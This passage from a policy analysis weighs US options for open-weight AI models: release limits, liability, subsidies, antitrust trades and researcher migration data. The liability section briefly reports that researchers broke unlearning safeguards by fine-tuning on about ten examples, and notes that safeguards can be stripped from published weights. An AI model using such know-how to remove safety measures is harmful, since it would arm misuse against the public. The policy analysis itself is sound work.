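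This reasoning covers the companies that train models but not the ones that build on them. If a rule stopped Nvidia from publishing a powerful Nemotron model, a start-up exempt from every test could still lose the model it had planned to use. Nvidia could offer the model as a service instead, which would suit a start-up that only needs the model's answers but not one that has to run the model itself. Researchers might lose less, because developers could give them access to a model's inner workings without posting the weights online. Zvi Mowshowitz passes on this suggestion in his blog post *AI #179 Part 2*, although he accepts that the weights could still leak.

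Supporters also argue that the American lead comes from chips and capital, which a rule on publishing weights would not remove. Mowshowitz cites OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio, which could cost more than $500 billion, including $350 billion for Nvidia chips. Few other countries could offer a developer anything comparable. But these advantages mainly protect the lead in closed models. American developers had the same chips and capital when they fell behind China in open models, so a release restriction could still put them further behind. Neither Amodei nor MacCarthy quantifies the possible loss.

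### Whether openness helps rivals

Some supporters go further and argue that publishing weights can itself cause the United States to lose its lead. A rival that downloads a model gets the result of an expensive training run for free and can adapt it. In 2024, NTIA listed among the arguments for restrictions that limits on specific advanced models might make it harder for "countries of concern" to build on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to an inconsistency in the Biden administration's export rule of January 2025, which controlled advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

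The best-known example involves Meta's Llama. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to create ChatBIT, which was designed to answer questions on military subjects. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. Meta said the use was unauthorised, and that a single outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI. A few days later, it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

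The episode showed that published weights can reach a rival's military researchers regardless of the licence. It did not show that Llama gave them anything they could not have got elsewhere, and events since have mostly supported Meta's reply. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also published six smaller models. It had built two of them on Llama, so American weights were still useful, but the other four on Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese military laboratory looking for a model to modify can now start with a stronger Chinese one, such as Kimi or GLM.

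The argument is much stronger for a model that is well ahead of anything a rival already has. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much difference publication would make. Suppose a model is worth *q* to a rival, who would otherwise obtain an adequate substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year, whether by theft, distillation, its own research or another country's release. If that rate is constant, publishing the model adds *q* × e^(−*λt*) to the rival's expected capability after *t* years.

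Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years. At that rate, the rival's benefit falls to about 39% of the model's full value one year after publication and about 15% after two. It falls faster if a Chinese company is about to publish an equivalent model. Nobody has measured the real rate, but under the formula an old Llama model benefits a rival much less than a new frontier model does. In either case, a rival that wants to train the next model still needs chips. As Astral Codex Ten notes, people with open weights can use a model but generally can't improve on it as a frontier laboratory could.

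Openness might also weaken the lead by taking revenue from the companies that hold it. After the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but personally supports open models, called them "inherently decelerationist". The worry is that free substitutes will remove the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that if customers switch, they have decided the best models are not worth the extra price, which is ordinary competition. It argues that Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that free models will destroy it.

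An invention can be worth far more than it cost and still lose money if competitors copy it within months, which is why patents exist. But restricting American weights would be a poor remedy, because the cheap models that threaten OpenAI's revenue are mostly Chinese.

### Compliance costs and large companies

Opponents argue that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. They call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. If testing a model costs $10 million, for example, that is 2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. The law firm Mishcon de Reya likewise argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that a well-funded frontier laboratory can absorb mandatory testing more easily than a small open-source team can.

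Mowshowitz replies that people make this accusation even when a proposal would burden only the leading companies. Mishcon de Reya thinks that exempting smaller developers below a capability threshold is "the right structure", but that AI laboratories should not set the threshold alone.

An exemption threshold based on revenue protects small companies but may miss a dangerous model that its developer gives away. One based on the computing power used in training may miss a model that became capable through distillation, with little computing power. Amodei would base the threshold on capability, which fits the danger better but protects small companies less, because a start-up would be exempt only while its model is weak. Reflection would therefore lose the exemption just as it caught up with its larger rivals. The government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests, although the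 company would still have to wait for the results.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It also argues that untested reforms fall unevenly on open developers. Supporters of limits can answer that testing models before release would give regulators the evidence this standard requires. Without testing, that evidence might come only after an attack.

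The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* argues that treating open and closed models identically would create paperwork without giving equal protection. This is a good argument against identical tests, but Tse and colleagues share this view and conclude that open models need a different, stricter test.

### Liability for modified versions

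A developer might also withhold a harmless model for fear of lawsuits over what other people do with it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes making developers legally responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to stop others from retraining their models for illegal activities, and for any harm that results if they don't. It is unclear what measures would meet this standard. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether publishing a model that later enables a major attack would be negligent.

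However, the institute's wording does not make developers liable for every modified version, and some precautions still work after a model is published. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on data without hazardous material resist harmful retraining much better than models that developers patch afterwards, and are no worse at unrelated tasks. Filtering is not a complete defence, because an attacker can still supply the missing information later. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by protecting developers from liability if they filter their data and their models pass a test after being deliberately modified. They could also require testing without creating new liability, as Amodei's proposal would allow.

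Liability is also meant to deter some releases. Commey points out that a company can gain customers and influence by publishing a model while other people are harmed by its misuse, so without liability it may publish too much. It is difficult to deter dangerous releases without also discouraging harmless ones.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap open ones threaten its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026 and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Commey explains that people should be cautious because keeping a model closed protects a developer's subscription revenue and hold over customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. The developer may therefore favour more restriction than is good for society.

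Some of Anthropic's conduct does not fit this explanation, though. A ban on Chinese models in the American market would have helped the company most directly, but Amodei opposed one while officials were considering it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* notes that he had also warned about his own models, and that the warnings helped prompt the government action that took those models offline. But the chip controls and action against distillation that he supports would both hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

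Anthropic's motives, like those of the industry letter's signatories, matter most for claims outsiders cannot check, such as how dangerous its unreleased models are. Z.AI also argues that some weights are too dangerous to publish, even though it stands to lose from any limit on open weights.

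## The case for government support of American open models

Some writers think that American open models need government support, not just the absence of a ban. American companies are already free to publish their weights, yet most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. These writers expect that to continue unless the government pays American developers to publish their weights, buys from them, or makes publication a condition of something they want.

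*China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. That can happen even if American models remain the best, because many tasks do not need the best model. A company that sorts customer emails, for example, will look for the cheapest model that sorts them well.

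Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* criticises Washington's reliance on export controls and sanctions. The article accepts that these can delay a competitor but says they don't produce scientific breakthroughs or attract entrepreneurs. It proposes judging American policy partly by whether the world's best engineers still want to start companies in the United States, so immigration and research funding are also relevant.

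### Why American releases are small and irregular

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an issue brief from October 2026, says that developers often choose Chinese models because American open releases are voluntary and occasional, so they cannot plan around the next one. A company that has fine-tuned a model wants to know that a better version is coming. The leading American laboratories do not release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

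In *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, Hsu also wants the United States and its allies to publish new models "on a dependable schedule". He reports that Chinese authorities have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models. Such limits could cut off American businesses' supply of new Chinese weights even if Washington took no action.

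American companies already publish some open models without government help. The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project, a public appeal from August 2025, later added a list of more than a dozen active American developers, including Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It estimated that China had a similar number of laboratories releasing good models, about 20. Many of the American models, however, were smaller and had more restrictive licences than the Chinese ones.

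Some companies, such as Nvidia, also have commercial reasons to publish. Brookings notes that highly profitable products have been built on open systems such as Linux and Android, and lists ways for open-weight companies to earn money, such as hosting and adapting models for customers. But Google can give Android away because it earns money from advertising and its app store. A start-up whose main asset is a free model has no such income, and some open-weight laboratories report trouble raising capital. The case for support is therefore much stronger for large, expensive models than for small ones, since companies already publish many small models.

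### The ATOM Project's open laboratories

The ATOM Project calls for several American laboratories to train open models, each with at least 10,000 leading AI chips. It argues that the United States had been relying on Meta alone to compete with five strong Chinese laboratories. With several American laboratories, one failed model would do less damage, and each laboratory could learn from the others' published work.

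Some advocates of government support want the money concentrated in a few places. They back the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing and data for many smaller projects, but say it cannot produce a leading model, because training one needs thousands of chips working together. They also want laboratories to publish training data, code and intermediate versions, so that researchers can see how a model acquired its abilities. Much American research on reasoning had come to depend on Alibaba's Qwen, whose training American researchers could not fully inspect.

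The appeal gives no cost for a laboratory. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them running all year would cost about $175 million, before staff and data. That is probably too little now, because the appeal estimated in 2025 that a leading model needed between 100 billion and somewhat more than 600 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is several times that size. Some signatories also have an interest in the outcome, since they run laboratories that could receive the money, such as Ai2 and Prime Intellect.

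### Hedlin's safety argument

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) accepts that open weights carry special risks, but thinks this is a reason for the United States to develop safer open models. The country has many of the leading safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it is well placed to find ways to remove dangerous abilities and make safeguards harder to strip out. New American models would spread these methods abroad. Hedlin compares this to the American decision to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

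Safer American open models would help ordinary users more than they would stop attackers. A foreign hospital that chose one over a Chinese model might be less exposed to hijacking, but a criminal would still download whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards. American safety research could make that harder only if Chinese developers also adopted its methods. They might have their own reasons to do so, just as the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent reactor accidents.

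Hedlin also argues that if the United States and China both publish frontier models, a safety agreement would impose similar duties on each. If only China does, an American proposal to regulate open weights may look like an attempt to cripple China's industry. The argument is plausible, although the United States could also offer limits on its closed models in exchange.

Hedlin's main proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would set standards for performance and safety and promise a fixed payment to any American laboratory that published a model meeting them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the company. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars. That is far more than the rent on ATOM's chips, but the commitment has to be large enough to persuade private investors to cover the whole cost of development and the risk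 of failure.

He also proposes that government agencies prefer secure American open models when they need to adapt a model or run it themselves, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. He suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights, which would let American open-weight developers legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. This would cost taxpayers nothing, but the price might be high because the seller would be helping to create a free competitor.

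### Antitrust protection in return for weights

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade that needs little public money. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2025) explains that cooperating on safety can raise concerns that companies are limiting output, dividing markets or sharing information. For example, an agreement to pause training when models become too dangerous is also an agreement to produce less. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's already public models in 2025, and suggests that they may have feared scrutiny from regulators.

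Under the proposal, a laboratory could claim a safe harbor from antitrust liability when it worked with competitors on safety or against theft and distillation. Sharing a list of accounts that seem to be distilling models is a modest form of cooperation. But AI companies have sought a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown of development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A broad exemption would be worth more to the companies, but it would also remove more of the competition that antitrust law protects.

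In return, laboratories that chose to claim the safe harbor would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. These versions could be older or smaller than a laboratory's best model, so the benefit to the public would depend on how far behind the frontier they were.

Before release, a model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation. By contrast, OpenAI judged its 2025 gpt-oss models safe under its own framework without external oversight, as Transformer notes. The evaluators would also need to test deliberately modified versions of the model, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

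A laboratory that would prefer to keep its weights private might also be content to fail the evaluation, since it could then keep its legal protection and publish nothing. The law could address this by requiring a substitute, such as a smaller model or one trained without hazardous data, and by withdrawing the safe harbor from a laboratory that repeatedly failed to provide one. A deadline also puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model. *Beyond the Binary* proposes using evidence of safety to decide when to open a model, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed date.

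The proposal is meant to lower prices through competition between hosts. When only the developer can sell access to a model, it can charge well above the cost of running it. Once the weights are public, Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and others can all sell the same model, and a host that charges too much loses customers to the rest. The Manhattan Institute expects this to push prices towards the cost of computing. This competition may also limit what developers can charge for slightly better closed models.

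Competition among hosts does not always lower prices at once. Most of Kimi K3's first hosts charged the same as Moonshot, its developer. They may have needed more time to compete, or Moonshot's price may already have been close to cost. Moonshot's licence terms for large hosts could also keep prices up. A law that required American laboratories to publish weights but let them write similar licences might do little for customers.

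The laboratories may not want the trade. Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have more legal room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. If he is right, they have little reason to give up valuable weights for more protection. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. If Congress passed it without conditions, the laboratories would get much of what they want without giving up their weights.

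The companies' request also faces political opposition. Law360 reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the companies to protect themselves from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it "a ruse". The Manhattan Institute's release obligation partly answers this criticism, because published weights would help competitors. However, the obligation could hurt Reflection and other American start-ups that specialise in open models, since they would have to compete with free models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

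### Comparing the instruments

The proposals aim at different measures of competitiveness, so a government would have to decide which of them it cared about most.

| Instrument | Cost | Main target | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year for each large laboratory | Where researchers work and laboratories train models | Helps safety research, but lets more developers build powerful open models |
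| Payment on delivery | Tens of billions of dollars, in Hedlin's estimate | Where companies publish, and whose models people use | Can reward safeguards, but puts stronger weights into circulation |
| Government purchasing | Little extra money, unless agencies have to accept worse or dearer models | Whose models people use, mainly in government | Can improve agencies' own security, with little effect on attackers |
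| Release obligations | Little public money, but lost sales for laboratories and perhaps less competition between them | Whose models people use, and how much American users gain | Requires evaluation first, but makes any mistake irreversible |
| Support with limits on Chinese models | The cost of the support, plus higher prices for some American users | The American share of the home market | Reduces business exposure to insecure models, while attackers can still download them |

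Public computing is the only one of these that would clearly give researchers a reason to stay in or move to the United States. The ATOM Project notes that many leading scientists have joined closed companies, and a well-equipped open laboratory would give them an alternative. Users would benefit only if the laboratory produced something useful. Release obligations, by contrast, could benefit users quickly even if no researcher changed jobs, because they draw on models that companies have already trained.

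Government purchasing alone is probably too small to support a frontier laboratory, but it could give a start-up a reliable first customer and let agencies find out whether the model worked. In another commentary, Hsu recommends a cheaper form of help, in which model developers work with the makers of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running models, so that open models perform well on American hardware.

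Combining government support with limits on Chinese models would appeal to American developers, who would receive help and lose their cheapest competitors. Some advocates justify the limits by comparing free Chinese models to dumping, which means selling exports at unfairly low prices to damage another country's industry. ATOM draws the same parallel. Truth on the Market finds this argument more plausible than the claim that open models destroy investment, but notes that accusations of dumping are heavily contested.

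The comparison with dumping doesn't fit well because Chinese developers give away the same weights at home. A trade authority could look at the cost of training instead, but by that test Meta and Nvidia would also be selling below cost. Security is a stronger reason to limit Chinese models, since independent testing found them easier to hijack than American ones. But it supports rules for sensitive uses better than protection for the whole market. A general limit would be unnecessary if American models became good enough for customers to choose them freely, and would otherwise force customers to use worse models.

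### Whether subsidies would back weak models

Officials may choose the wrong laboratories, or keep funding a favoured one after it has fallen behind. The risk is high in AI because standards change quickly. A model that met a target written in August 2025 could have been far behind Kimi K3 by July 2026.

Hedlin's plan deals with part of this problem, because a laboratory that missed the standard would receive nothing. To keep the standard current, the government could require a model to match the best open-weight model available at delivery, on tests the developer had not seen. Investors might then find the payment too uncertain, but that is better than paying for a model nobody wants. ATOM's laboratories, by contrast, would need money before they had proved anything. Funding several for a limited period and renewing only those that did well would contain the losses, although it conflicts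 with the wish to concentrate chips in a few places.

A subsidy can also be wasted on a good model if the company would have published it anyway. If Nvidia already planned to publish its next Nemotron model, for example, paying for it would add to Nvidia's profits without adding a model. The government cannot easily tell what a company would have done without the money, but it could reduce the waste by setting the standard well above what American companies currently publish.

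### Whether scheduled releases would arm rivals

One objection to government support is that the Chinese army can use anything an American laboratory publishes, just as American start-ups can. This objection predates the current proposals. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, Representative Michael McCaul argued that a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing open weights was necessary to "keep American AI out of China's hands". He was responding to the news that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama.

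The usual reply is that rivals gain little from a model if they already have one as good. Whether this holds depends on how long laboratories wait to release their models. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. If American laboratories published their best models after a year, those models would be roughly five to eight months behind the open models already available. Rivals would gain very little from them, but few customers would want them. If the laboratories waited only three months, their models would be one to four months ahead of other open models, which would interest customers but also foreign armies and criminals.

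These figures cover only cyber abilities, and a model can be ahead in one field and behind in another. Some customers would also accept a slightly weaker American model because they trust it more. Even so, by the time a model is old enough to be harmless, it will often be too outdated to win back much of the market. The Manhattan Institute's risk evaluation could screen out the most dangerous models, but a model that passes a test for biological and cyber risks can still help a rival with ordinary military planning or research on its next model.

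One compromise would be to publish an American model once a foreign open model matched it. This would add little danger and give American users a domestic alternative of similar quality. But the release date would depend on Chinese developers, so businesses would lose the predictable schedule that was supposed to attract them.

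## Whether researchers and companies move when rules tighten

The claim that AI rules drive people abroad rests mostly on warnings. A company that opposes a bill has a reason to threaten to leave, whether or not it would. Counts of actual moves are better evidence, but they don't show why people moved, and researchers also move for pay, visas and family. Attributing moves to a rule requires an estimate of how many people would have moved without it.

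### Where leading AI researchers work

The largest recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. It uses the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI research conferences, which accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of those authors and treated the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin.

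| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of researchers who took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

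These figures do not show a mass departure from America. Nearly all of China's gain came from researchers who took their first degree in China and also work there. Their share of the sample grew from about 26% to about 39%, roughly half because China trained more of the authors and half because more of them stayed. The United States kept 89% of the researchers who took their first degrees there, a higher share than China (69%) or Europe (60%).

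The study also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These numbers seem to compare where people took their first degree with where they work now. If so, they reflect moves made at any time since that degree and don't measure how many people moved in 2025.

The data have some weaknesses. The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, and the new data come from OpenReview, a platform where researchers report their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). A count of conference authors also misses people who stop publishing, such as a researcher who joins OpenAI in San Francisco and writes no more papers. This may matter more each year. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), industry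 contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications in 2022 but only six in 2024, while its share of notable new models kept growing. The American share of the people who build leading models is therefore probably higher than 34%.

The Stanford report also tracks movement, using a company's data on AI authors and inventors outside China. Net flow into the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, so they probably describe monthly flows. If so, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, when it had about 220,500 AI authors and inventors.

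Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of the AI Index report, says the number of scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. But these percentages appear to describe net migration, which would also fall if arrivals held steady and more scholars left.

The timing gives little support to the idea that AI regulation caused the decline. An 80% fall in one year implies a net flow of about 130 in 2024, so the decline began while politicians were proposing licences for open models. But it continued through 2025, when the Trump administration endorsed open models and tightened immigration. The researchers did not obviously go to Canada either, since it lost more people than it gained in 2025. Some of the fall may not be specific to America. *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, reports that international moves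 by people with doctorates, in all fields, fell 19% in a year.

### Following the same people

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed individual researchers, so it can show who left, unlike counts of different authors in different years. It started with 100 researchers who had earned their first degree in China, had a paper at NeurIPS in 2019 and worked or studied at an American institution that year. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had gone to other countries. With a sample this small, the share of similar researchers who stayed could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

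The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. No American rule prevented him from publishing weights at home, so a release restriction cannot explain why Moonshot, one of the best-known open-weight developers, is in Beijing. National totals could understate the effect of losing even a few such people.

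Findings on DeepSeek's staff look worse for the United States. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States also returned to China.

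Johnston and Zegart studied only people who had helped write a DeepSeek paper, so a high rate of return to China was almost inevitable. A Chinese researcher who stayed at Google would not be in their data. The study is more useful for showing how many Chinese researchers never came to America. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, so American rules could not have driven them out.

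### Why researchers move

Sheehan and Zhuang describe several pressures on Chinese researchers in America. Since 2018, visa restrictions and delays have left some unsure whether they could finish their degrees. Prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in prominent cases, many of which later collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt the government had racially profiled them.

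China also became more attractive. Sheehan said in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the United States, but now China has many such jobs too. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Ma described reasons to leave the United States as well as reasons to move to China, and mentioned pay at Chinese AI companies, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Returning researchers also talk about being closer to their families. Computing power is a reason to stay in the United States, which still has far better access to advanced chips.

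These accounts do not mention limits on publishing as a reason to leave, but no rule imposes such limits now, so the omission is weaker evidence than it may seem. Researchers' choice of employer is slightly better evidence. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, and many had moved there from universities, where they would usually have been freer to publish. They may have valued pay, computing power or a chance to work on leading models more than openness. But people who accept a private employer's secrecy might still resent a legal ban, and those who care most about publishing may have stayed in universities.

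What people say about leaving can also differ greatly from what they do. ICAS's *Coming Home*, an article on Chinese engineers in America, cites a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, 61% of whom had considered leaving the country. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, only 13% left. The survey covered all sciences, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this wide is a reason not to use stated intentions to predict departures.

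Companies' statements need similar caution. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned that immigration policies "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees" (quoted in Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The government had approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic since the 2021 fiscal year. The administration had also proposed a fee of $103,265 on some H-1B petitions, after a federal judge blocked an earlier one of $100,000. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) goes further in its headline than the filing does. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic did not report a wave of resignations.

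There is causal evidence that visa rules can move work abroad. The annual cap on new H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies that relied heavily on the visas then hired more people at their foreign offices than those that did not, particularly in Canada, India and China. But unlike a visa refusal, which keeps a worker out of the country, a ban on publishing weights would leave the worker free to stay and do something else.

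### Warnings over California's bills

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that Wiener's bill SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, could cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decide not to release models in California. Wiener replied that moving would achieve little, because the bill applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. He added that the industry had made the same threat over California's privacy law and had not carried it out.

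The veto prevented a direct test of these predictions. The closest available test is SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still headquartered in California. Anthropic released Fable 5 five months after the law took effect, and was still based in San Francisco when it filed to go public in October.

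This is good evidence against the idea that any safety law would drive the leading developers out of California, but much weaker evidence about the effect SB 1047 would have had. Legislators left out of SB 53 the duties that open-weight developers had found most threatening, including the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the law does not stop anyone from publishing weights. Anthropic had endorsed it. The law has also been in force for less than a year, and a company might open its next laboratory elsewhere long before it moved its headquarters.

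Some technology companies left California while SB 1047 was under debate, but an analyst could easily blame the wrong rule for their departure. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, and he blamed a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. The following month he came out in favour of SB 1047. A move to Texas would also take jobs from California without sending any innovation overseas.

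### Meta's European licences

A company can also respond to rules by withholding a product. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the European Union because regulators there were too unpredictable. Its main concern was how data protection law applied to training on Europeans' posts, not the EU's new AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, which had almost the same data protection law, because it saw less uncertainty about how British regulators would apply the law. So developers may care less about the wording of a rule than about whether they can predict how officials will enforce it.

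Meta carried out its threat in the licence for Llama 3.2, published that September, which withheld rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use the text-only models, as well as finished products that others had built with the multimodal ones. Meta put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025, but it did not close its AI laboratory in Paris.

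European businesses therefore lost access to a model, but Meta's researchers did not move. The closest American equivalent would be a foreign developer refusing to license its weights to Americans because of an American rule. A release restriction would affect Nvidia or Reflection differently, because it would come from their home government and could cover everything they publish. If it applied to publication anywhere, they could not avoid it by excluding American users from the licence.

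Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, is a better example of a company facing rules at home. It stayed in Paris and kept publishing weights after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Mistral is only one company, and those duties do not ban publication. But researchers do not seem to be leaving Europe because of its stricter rules either. The Carnegie Endowment study found that Europe had become slightly more attractive to leading AI researchers since 2022, although it still lost many of those it trained. BCG found that English-speaking countries were losing ground to continental Europe among mobile researchers in all fields.

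### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much more abrupt than any of these laws. Anthropic received it on the afternoon of Friday 12 June and turned off the models that night. The company said the government had not specified its security concerns, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

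Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees who were not citizens. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) exaggerates in saying that Anthropic had to "halt its activities for two weeks"; the company's less powerful Claude models remained available. Before the order ended, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web.

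The effect on Anthropic's development work is much less clear than the effect on its customers. The Associated Press reported that people had lost access to the models, but reported no cancelled training or move abroad. The order probably disrupted some research. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that export controls can apply when foreign employees use a model indirectly, for example through an internal tool that automatically sends it requests. A foreign engineer at Anthropic would have had to avoid such tools or switch them to an older model.

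Kitson also reports that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify had adopted Chinese open models. They did so to cut costs, so their choice does not show the effect of the order. A company can also change models without moving abroad.

The order lasted only 18 days. Few people could find a job abroad, get a visa and move their family in that time, and few would try if they expected the order to end soon. A permanent rule might have a much larger effect. The order also applied to closed models, which Anthropic could switch back on once it ended. An open-weight developer waiting for permission to publish would have no service to restore, and might lose its users to a newer Chinese model in the meantime.

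The episode does suggest that the legal form of a release restriction could matter a lot for researchers. Export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's country. If the government used export controls to stop Nvidia from publishing a model, some of Nvidia's foreign engineers might need a licence to work on it. In 2019 only 31% of the researchers at American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's data had taken their first degree in the United States. Many of the others have since become citizens or permanent residents, but the rule could still exclude many skilled people from their own projects, which would give them a strong reason to leave. Mandatory testing before release would delay publication but wouldn't stop any of them from working.

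### How to measure the effect of a release restriction

No American law has stopped a developer from publishing weights, so no study could have measured how many people such a law would drive abroad. If Congress passed one, economists could compare researchers who work on the models it covered with similar researchers at companies that already kept their models private. Both groups would face the same visa rules and much the same job market. If departures from the country then rose more in the first group, that would be evidence that the law caused the difference.

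Suppose that 2% of each group moved abroad in the year before the law, and that 5% of the open-weight researchers and 4% of the others left in the year after. Departures rose by three percentage points among open-weight researchers, but they also rose by two points in the other group, probably because of something other than the law, such as a new visa fee. The estimated effect of the law is the difference, one percentage point.

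The comparison would have to begin before legislators announced the law, since some people might leave in anticipation. Economists would also need to record where each person went. An open-weight researcher who joined Anthropic would be a loss to open development but not to the United States, and would make the two groups harder to separate. Economists would have to track projects too, since a project can move abroad without its staff.

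Even a well-designed study might not give a clear answer. With 1,000 researchers in each group, chance alone would typically shift the estimate in this example by about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the effect. Such a study could detect a large exodus within a year, but it would need far more people or several years of data to tell a small exodus from none.

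## What earlier controls on encryption, satellites and stem cell research did

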